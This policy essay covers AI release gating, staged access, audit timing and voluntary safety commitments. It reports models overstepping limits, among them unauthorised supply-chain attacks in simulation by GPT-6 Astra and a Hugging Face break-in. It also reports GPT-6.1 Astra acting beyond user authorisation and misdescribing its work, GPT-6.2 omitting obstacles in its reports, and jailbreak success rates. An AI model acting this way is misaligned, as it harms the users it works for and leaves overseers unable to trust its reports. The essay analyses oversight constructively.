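The strict rule also raises more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one of three tests will flag it 27% of the time. Requiring two alarms out of three would cut that to 3%, but would let a dangerous model through 10% of the time instead of 0.8%. By the cost-loss reasoning that applies to evacuations, if one model in five is dangerous, the strict rule does less harm on average when a miss is more than about ten times as harmful as a false alarm. A miss is probably that harmful for a model that might help with a serious attack.

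A developer may fairly test again after an alarm if it has changed something that could have caused the alarm, such as a filter or the model's training. It needs new questions, though, because the model may have learned the old ones. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. OpenAI also checks that Astra resists the jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that earlier testers found, then has its attackers look for new ones.

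To keep itself from choosing the rule after seeing the results, the developer can record a few things before testing starts:

- which checkpoint it is testing, with what tools and computing budget
- how many attempts count, and how many alarms block release
- what change would justify a retest, and who writes the new questions
- the last date for testing, and what happens if the result is still unclear

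### Between yes and no

Release decisions are easier if the developer can take a small step, learn from it and then decide on the next.

| Option | What the developer can learn before the next step | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Results of longer or better tests, and whether new safeguards work | The delay itself, though not the lost time |
| Limited access | Faults that vetted customers notice, but little about how criminals would use the model | Future access |
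| Staged features | Whether safeguards hold against the public while the riskiest functions stay closed | Access to a feature, but not what people did with it |
| General access | Real attempts at misuse, and rare failures | Future access, but not past harm or outputs that rivals have copied |
| Published weights | What strangers can make the model do without the developer's safeguards | Nothing, though the developer can stop publishing later versions |

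A release stage can reveal rare failures only if it lasts long enough. Suppose a serious failure happens once in 100,000 sessions. The developer needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A hundred vetted customers who each run 100 sessions a day would take a month to reach that number, while a public service with ten million sessions a day would take about 43 minutes. If the vetted stage lasted only a week, the developer would have about an even chance of seeing the failure before public release.

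In practice, release stages are often short. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the weights were expected about a week later, according to *Kimi and Xi* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. A week may be enough to find common faults, but it is very little time to learn about misuse before releasing the weights, which nobody can reverse.

OpenAI used more release stages for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On November 5, the company gave a small group of vetted customers access to the model and planned to extend access over several weeks to everyone approved for its most advanced security tier. The same day, it opened the older, weaker GPT-5.6 Cyber to that whole tier.

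This order gives defenders a head start. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to release fixes. The length of that head start matters less than how many people have installed the fixes. A developer could therefore widen access once, for example, 90% of users are running a repaired version, with a later date as a fallback.

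### Claude Mythos Preview: a newer checkpoint changes the result

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Airbus Protect (2026), Anthropic restricted the model to a group of partners working on defence, under its Project Glasswing initiative.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment.

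On May 13, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully between versions of one model, even without a new release.

The increase from three successes to six could partly be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. The first success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out an ability, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail all ten about 5% of the time.

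Three successes were already enough to worry about for a release decision, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 66%. If each has a 60% chance, it is 94%. Real attackers would have a harder time than this suggests, because AISI's networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

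The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow for each attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. A determined attacker might use more. The developer should report the token limit with the score, and if a test with a low limit finds no dangerous capability, treat that as weak evidence that the model lacks it.

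An approval should therefore apply only to the checkpoint that the evaluators tested. Otherwise a developer could get approval for the April checkpoint and quietly give its customers the May one. Not every small change needs a full round of tests, but a quick rerun of the hardest tasks would have revealed this one.

Anthropic's restriction gave defenders limited time. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. If he was right, defenders had at most about nine months from the April announcement before a similar model existed outside Anthropic's control, possibly with published weights.

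### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, so it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls and scaled up tests of its safeguards. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Among other things, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it.

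OpenAI released the model two days later because it judged that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. This combined limited access with staged features, but the public stage came too soon for OpenAI to learn much from the limited release.

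Some of the new safeguards were clearly better than the old ones. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore can't rely on refusals alone, and it also monitors account activity across conversations.

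Evidence on whether Astra would itself act without authorisation is less consistent. OpenAI modelled a test on the Hugging Face break-in, with very hard hacking tasks and tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

AISI published contrary findings after the launch. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

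Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI may also have trained away the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in without changing a broader tendency. A majority vote between the two tests would have tied. A rule that one alarm blocks release would have required either a delay or evidence that the classifiers stopped attacks like those AISI found.

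OpenAI may have known some of this before launch, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on AISI's alignment evaluation. The public and most customers could not compare the results until later. A developer that wants outsiders to check its reasoning should publish the release decision, its reasons for going ahead, and any alarming results from an evaluator at the same time.

Evaluators also need enough time to find such problems. The study of external access cited earlier found that some outside evaluators get less than a week. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the first warning, having delayed parts of its development and release. It used that time to build and test safeguards as well as to measure the model. A new safeguard that takes three weeks to build and then two weeks to test would not fit in 27 days.

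### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopping after a failed test

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release on September 28 because the model did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, or inaccurately described what it had done.

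Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in making a model more persistent. Mint reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. A persistent model is more useful, but it may also carry on when it should ask permission. A test of usefulness alone would have supported release.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, and it came at a commercially awkward time, just before the company's developer conference. But the delay was narrower than the headlines suggested, because on September 29 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it described as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and professional work. Problems in one model don't prove that a related model has them, but they are a reason to run the failed tests on both.

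Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after scrapping GPT-6.1. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

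Perhaps the fault was much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI judged that monitoring made up for it. The company may also have accepted in GPT-6.2 what it had rejected in GPT-6.1. Jain said publicly that the earlier model "didn't quite meet the bar", so outsiders can't tell these possibilities apart. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, together with the pass mark.

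### Whether waiting teaches anything

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt a technology whose harms it does not yet understand. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), present a model in which slower adoption is better while people are still learning about the harms. Joshua Gans, in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), replies that people can learn about some harms only by using the technology, so delaying adoption can postpone both the harms and learning about them.

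They differ mainly on where the information comes from. For example, if a model makes a certain costly mistake once in 100,000 sessions, staff who run 1,000 test sessions a day would see it about once in 100 days, while a limited release with 100,000 sessions a day would show it about once a day. If each mistake costs $10,000, a few days of limited use are a cheap way to learn, and a 100-day delay probably costs more than it saves. If a single mistake could cost $1 billion, the developer should pay for more testers, even if they learn slowly.

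Gans's argument therefore works best for harms that are frequent, small and visible, such as an assistant that deletes the wrong file. It works less well for deliberate misuse. Vetted customers rarely include criminals, so a limited release may run for months without revealing what criminals could do. Criminals who succeed after a general release won't report it. The argument also doesn't help much with published weights, because developers learn about the harms too late to act on them.

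Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay depends on the wait producing information, either from planned tests or from rivals' releases. Before agreeing to a delay, a regulator should also ask which results would end it. Some of the time can be used to work on safeguards that are useful whatever the tests show.

According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises a November 18 post by OpenAI, the company requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training as part of a safety case. OpenAI expects this to slow its releases but make it more confident in them.

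### What a six-month hold would do to rivals

A common objection to waiting is that a rival will use the time to catch up. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). The objection would be strong if Chinese companies advanced at the same speed whatever American companies did.

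tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the present lead is therefore the wrong number to look at. What matters is how large the lead would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese models depend partly on Chinese chips, talent and data, and partly on things that come from the United States. These include distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

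In December 2026, ChinaTalk tried to estimate the effect. It distinguishes slowing development from holding finished models back from public release for longer. In the second case, American companies keep improving their internal models, while Chinese companies have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk calls this learning "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, copying published ideas, and buying training data once it gets cheaper.

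The estimate starts from a gap of about seven months between public American and Chinese models. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. The think tank IFP estimated that an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens it by somewhat more.

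The next table illustrates how these figures apply to a six-month hold, assuming that both sides otherwise progress at a steady pace.

| Progress that Chinese companies lose during the hold | Chinese gap with the best public American model | Chinese gap with the best internal American model |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | 7 months | 9 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
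| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

ChinaTalk's example corresponds to the last row. American companies release six months later, Chinese companies lose six months of new models, and the public gap stays the same while the gap with internal models grows. Even in the second row, the internal gap does not shrink. The United States is therefore unlikely to lose its technical lead by holding releases, but American companies could lose sales if customers see Chinese models nearly catch up.

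The closest row depends on how much Chinese companies still gain from drafting. Some evidence suggests they gain a lot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Z.AI's next flagship model missed its November date partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. But Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's design.

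Better safeguards also weaken the case that a hold would slow rivals further. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its measures had cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that reduction lasts, Chinese companies have already lost most of what they could learn through distillation, so a hold would take little more from them and the result would be closer to the second row. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures, and the code a model writes for customers stays visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

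New limits on computing power make the effect harder to measure. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that an American rule on overseas data centres took effect on November 19. It quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects measures against distillation to affect updates to existing models sooner, and limits on computing power to affect large training runs for new ones. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, both measures will be plausible causes, and a simultaneous American hold would add a third.

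A government could try a one-month hold first and watch how rivals respond. It would need to track the internal gap as well as the public one, so American companies would have to report confidentially how capable their unreleased models are. If Chinese releases kept their old pace through several such holds, the second row would be the better guide, and American companies would lose most of their visible lead in a six-month hold.

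## Scheduling audits

A developer bases its release decision largely on its own account of its tests and safeguards, and outsiders need an audit to check that account. An audit at release comes too late for some problems. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

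The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves the timing to developers, who may bring in assessors when they expect the most meaningful test results. This is reasonable for testing a finished model, but it also lets a company schedule its audit for a period when auditors are likely to find little.

### When to come

Charnock and colleagues compare several ways to time an audit. Letting the developer decide gives the weakest assurance, because nobody has committed to another audit. An illustrative calculation helps to compare fixed dates with unannounced audits.

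Suppose a developer breaks one of its safety rules, and any auditor who visits in the meantime will notice. If auditors come once a year on a known date, a breach that starts just after they leave lasts 12 months. If they come at random, four times a year on average, it lasts three months on average. The chance that no random visit happens for t months is:

chance = e^(−visits per year × t ÷ 12)

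For six months, that is e^(−2), so the breach has a 13.5% chance of lasting longer than that.

Most of the improvement comes from visiting four times as often. Four known dates a year would also limit the breach to three months, with no chance of six. Surprise matters when the developer can stop the breach before the auditors arrive, so the last column of this table covers a breach that starts just after a visit and lasts only one month.

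| Schedule | Average length of a lasting breach | Longest possible | Chance of catching a one-month breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known date a year | 12 months | 12 months | 0% |
| Four known dates a year | 3 months | 3 months | 0% |
| Random visits, averaging four a year | 3 months | No limit | 28% |
| One visit on a random day in each quarter | 3 months | Almost 6 months | 6% |
| Two known dates a year, plus random visits averaging two | 3.8 months | 6 months | 15% |

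The fourth schedule looks like a good compromise but gives up most of the surprise. A company that has had its visit early in a quarter knows that nobody will come until the next one. The last schedule keeps some surprise all year and still guarantees a visit every six months. (Its figures are for a breach that starts just after one of the known dates.)

Many faults are honest mistakes, which can start at any time. An auditor who makes four evenly spaced visits a year would find such a mistake after a month and a half on average, compared with three months if the visits were random but averaged four a year. An auditor who mainly expects mistakes should therefore favour regular dates, and one who suspects concealment should add random visits.

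Auditors can also miss a breach. If each random visit has a 50% chance of catching it, the breach's average length doubles to six months, and the chance that it lasts longer than that rises to 37%.

### What notice does to surprise

An unannounced visit works only if the auditors can start before the developer has time to hide a breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may need time to vet visitors, prepare devices, find staff to supervise them and arrange interviews, and may even have to pause or change a large training run. If all this takes two weeks, a developer that can hide a breach in two days will have time to do so before the audit starts.

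A developer and its auditors can do most of the preparation before anyone picks a date. The developer could vet a pool of auditors each year, keep their laptops locked up on its premises and name the employees who will escort the auditors. The auditors could then give an hour's notice and ask first for records, which they can read without interrupting a training run.

Auditors can also keep much of the benefit of surprise on a scheduled visit by choosing what to examine when they arrive. For example, they might pick five training runs at random from the past six months and ask for the logs. Even if the company knows the date months ahead, it would have to falsify the records of every run to be sure of deceiving them. Charnock and colleagues accept that unannounced visits add little where the evidence is hard to manipulate.

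Certain events can also trigger a review between visits. The paper suggests, for instance, a large gain in capability, a change to the permissions of AI agents or the failure of a safeguard. Outsiders cannot see many of these events, so the developer should have a deadline for reporting each one, and the auditors should check its records on their next visit for any it didn't report.

### How long to stay

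A fixed-length audit is easy to staff, but the auditors have to choose the length before they understand what they are auditing. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they and OpenAI initially planned for two days on site. The investigators needed more time to settle questions and fix weaknesses in early versions of their report, and OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days.

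Even then, the investigators had too much material to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the AI agents they used for analysis often gave answers that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators also could not query the model involved, and extra days alone would not have given them that access.

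A flexible audit ends when the auditors have finished an agreed list of tests or answered each question with enough confidence. This makes it harder for the developer to plan its staff time, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a maximum length, or a rule that both sides must agree to any extension. The maximum is better for the auditors, because a company that dislikes where an inquiry is going can refuse to extend it. The OpenAI agreement might have allowed two days plus up to eight more at the investigators' request.

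The audits so far have varied a lot in length.

| Audit | Time | People |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks | One |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face incident | Six days | Three |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on the monitoring of agents | July 21 to August 11, 2026 | Two |
| Transluce at OpenAI, on alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Not announced |
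| Apollo Research at OpenAI, on models that subvert controls | Four months | Six |

METR also spent 11 weeks on its investigation of AI research at Anthropic.

### The case for staying permanently

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A company's models, tools and monitoring change between visits, and a permanent team can see these changes as they happen. The team can start investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract, and it can check whether a repair still works months later. It also only has to learn the company's systems once. If setting up takes one week of every three-week visit, a team that visits four times a year spends four of its 12 weeks setting up.

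Charnock and colleagues concede that permanent audit teams have three drawbacks, the first being that they need many more staff. For example, two auditors who make four three-week visits a year spend about 5.5 person-months at a company, while a permanent team of six would spend 72, or 13 times as much. Five companies would need 30 full-time auditors, and few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to take staff from other work, such as testing models before release.

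Auditors who share an office with a company for a year may also come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Rotating them reduces this risk, but each replacement has to learn the systems from scratch. Alternatively, colleagues who work elsewhere could review the findings from time to time.

The third drawback is the risk to confidentiality, since a resident auditor will overhear things unrelated to the audit. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. In the summer pilot it describes, OpenAI escorted the researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. A waiting period before auditors may join a competitor would also help. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

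The argument for keeping auditors at a company continuously is strong where systems change every few weeks, but the evidence for it in AI comes from a handful of short pilots. A smaller version would keep two permanent auditors at each company and bring in specialists for particular questions. The permanent staff would take 24 person-months a year. This arrangement would probably catch most of the changes a team of six would notice, though it could not test them all.

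### What resident inspectors have missed

Nuclear plants and large banks have had resident inspectors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two inspectors at each plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently at those with assets above $500 billion.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors had known about signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed on the information. The NRC had also wanted vulnerable plants to check for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until mid-February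 2002.

Bank examiners have had similar failures. A US Senate inquiry found in 2013 that JPMorgan Chase had left data on a fast-growing trading portfolio out of its regular reports to its regulator, the OCC, which had dozens of examiners at the bank. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion. At Wells Fargo, staff opened accounts without customers' permission. The OCC's own review found that its examiners had known of 700 related whistleblower complaints by early 2010, but regulators did not penalise the bank over the accounts until 2016.

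Inspectors were already on site in all of these cases, so more frequent visits would not have solved the problems. At Davis-Besse they needed to understand what they saw, at JPMorgan they needed data the bank did not volunteer, and at Wells Fargo they needed to act. These cases don't prove that resident inspection fails, since nobody keeps a comparable list of the accidents it prevented. But they are a reason not to measure an audit's quality by the number of days on site.

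Evaluators at an AI company are also in a weaker position than these inspectors. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, while an invited evaluator can only report. Charnock and colleagues therefore want serious or unresolved findings to go to a named executive, then to the board and, in the worst cases, to a government body. Each step should have a deadline; for example, an evaluator might go to the board if the executive has not responded within seven days.

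### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access that OpenAI's employees have, after Dario Amodei had made a similar commitment for Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two public reports; OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
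| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Training runs, examined through the model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

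Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the arrangement as a pilot with "scoped" access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo gave no start date.

Critics replied that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, who recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

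OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics are right that the first phase fell short of the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Transluce has no reason to understate it. A later phase could still meet the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with about eight weeks of broader access, and whether that happens will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the November announcement.

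Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions that it has agreed with OpenAI. This may be the most important limit for scheduling, though it attracted less attention than others. OpenAI released three models in the 11 weeks from early September to mid-November. At that pace, it will release several more during Apollo's four months, and Apollo may have to negotiate before it can follow a problem from one model to the next. The agreement could instead cover every model that OpenAI starts using during those months.

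### When to publish

Auditors should tell the company about a dangerous flaw at once. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one of the flaws that METR reported in March. The public report has to come later, because the company needs time to correct errors in it and remove secrets, and readers could exploit a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

Without a deadline, the company can use this stage to delay bad news. METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the company's safety tests of an open-weight model. For a broader report in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish without their approval. The summer pilot on monitoring was more restrictive than that. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

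The November agreements are better. Transluce and Apollo may both say how redactions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will also give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But if Apollo learns something from an employee, it must confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Apollo's agreement should treat silence for, say, ten working days as a refusal, since a slow answer could otherwise delay the report.

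Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sends a Risk Report to external reviewers within a week of giving it to its board, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic must get this review if the report covers a model past its threshold for automated research and omits too much for outsiders to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, though that review may be private. In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the automated research threshold because of its overall rate of progress. Since the rule for heavily redacted reports depends on a particular model, it is unclear whether that decision is enough to make a review compulsory without a request from the trust.

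A workable timetable might give the company 14 days to request redactions, and auditors could publish the report a week later, noting anything still in dispute. They could withhold details of an unrepaired flaw for longer, up to the 90 days that security researchers commonly give software companies to fix one. That limit would stop a company from keeping a finding secret by never fixing the problem.

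### When a finding expires

The summer pilot at OpenAI examined the monitoring system as it stood on July 21. The summary came out 93 days later, on October 22. OpenAI had been expanding the system during the pilot and said it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Readers in October therefore learned much less about the system then in use than about the July version.

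The chance that an audit finding still describes the system falls quickly. Suppose a company makes an important change to its monitoring every two months on average, at random times. The chance that it has made no such change is about 22% after 93 days and 0.2% after a year.

An audit report should therefore give each finding an expiry date, along with the changes that would end it sooner. These examples are suggestions.

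| Finding | Expires after | Expires sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint does not try to evade its controls | Three months | The developer trains it further or gives it new tools |
| The monitoring system catches most forbidden actions | Three months | The system changes, or a much more capable model comes under it |
| The developer has repaired a flaw | Six months | Staff change that part of the system |
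| The developer tested every model before release last year | Never, but it covers only that year | Someone finds missing or false records |

Once a finding expires, the developer can't cite it as current evidence until somebody checks it again, even though it may still be true. The check may take only a day if the developer keeps a complete list of changes and the auditor sees that none of them affects the finding.

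### What a yearly audit can still tell

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. Anthropic's policy similarly promises an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its main procedures. That review does not cover whether the results were safe.

A yearly verdict that a company's models are safe would be out of date for most of the year. Anthropic released or announced at least ten models between its February Risk Report and mid-November 2026, roughly one a month. At that rate, if an audit tested the newest model, a newer one would replace it about a month later. Between yearly audits, time horizons would grow 3.6-fold at METR's slowest doubling time and 17-fold at its fastest.

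A yearly audit can be more useful if it reviews what the company did over the past year. The auditor can check whether the company ran the required tests before each of its ten releases, reported incidents on time and made the repairs it promised. Those findings remain valid when new models come out. The auditor should review every release because a small sample can easily miss a violation. If the company skipped the tests for one of the ten models, an auditor who examined three at random would have only a 30% chance of discovering it.

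The Illinois requirement is useful for checking compliance, as long as nobody presents it as a safety certificate for the current model. An audit can find a missed test up to a year late, so regulators also need faster checks on live systems, such as quarterly visits or resident evaluators.

Other proposals deal more with who audits than with when. In their 2025 versions, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Registration could help with timing indirectly, because a regulator that wants to send auditors at short notice needs a list of qualified people.

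President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that puts off an audit faces no legal penalty under it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. Those assessments end after weeks or months, so each company that signed should publish the date of its next assessment before the current auditors leave.

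## Writing commitments that hold when the forecast is wrong

An audit can show whether a developer kept its promises, but most of those promises are voluntary, and the developer can rewrite them, which it is most tempted to do when its forecast turns out to be wrong.

A plan describes what a developer intends to do if events go roughly as expected, so others have little reason to complain if the developer changes it in response to new facts. By making a commitment, a developer invites other people to rely on it. An engineer may take a job because of the commitment, or a legislator may leave a gap in a law because the developer has promised to cover it. These people lose out if the developer drops the commitment once it becomes hard to keep.

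A forecast error can quickly raise the cost of keeping a commitment. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model above a capability threshold until certain safeguards are ready. It expects to reach the threshold and finish the safeguards in 18 months, so the promise seems to cost nothing. Then a model crosses the threshold after nine months. If the safeguards still take 18 months, keeping the promise delays the release by nine months, which costs $1.8 billion if the model would have earned $200 million a month. The danger is the same as when the developer made the promise, but the developer never decided whether avoiding it was worth $1.8 billion.

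### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, described a kind of promise that needs no date. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delaying release or development if it needs more time to put them in place. For example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help.

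People who disagree about when a model will have a dangerous ability can still agree on such a rule. Someone who thinks the ability is 20 years away gives up little by signing, because the rule requires no delay until a model has it.

An if-then rule still requires a forecast, because safeguards take time to prepare. The "if" also has to be something evaluators can observe, and they often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

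Karnofsky also anticipated that careful companies might keep such commitments while careless ones rushed ahead. He suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a rival without such a commitment was close to building a more capable model.

### What two central banks learned

Central banks have tried tying their promises to dates and to thresholds. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England cut their interest rates almost as far as they could. They then tried to lower longer-term borrowing costs by telling the public how long they expected to keep rates low. This is called forward guidance.

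The Federal Reserve first tied its interest rate guidance to a date, saying on August 9, 2011 that it expected to keep rates exceptionally low "at least through mid-2013". During 2012 it moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. Each move was hard to interpret, because a later date could mean the economy looked worse or the Fed had decided to support it for longer.

In December 2012, the Federal Reserve replaced the date in its interest rate guidance with a condition. It would keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that it did not forecast inflation above 2.5% and the public's long-term inflation expectations stayed stable. If the economy recovered sooner than expected, the commitment would end sooner, and the Fed would not have to announce a new date.

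The Bank of England made a similar promise in August 2013, when unemployment was 7.8%. It would not raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. The promise would lapse early if forecast inflation got too high, if the public's inflation expectations were no longer stable, or if low rates threatened financial stability. The Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7%, but the official figure was already 7.1% in January 2014, and the Bank replaced the guidance on February 12.

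| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment threshold | 6.5%, set in December 2012 | 7%, set in August 2013 |
| When the bank expected to reach it | About mid-2015 | About mid-2016 |
| When official figures first showed unemployment below it | For April 2014 | For the three months to February 2014 |
| When the bank dropped the threshold | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| First rate rise | December 2015, with unemployment at about 5% | November 2017, with unemployment at 4.3% |

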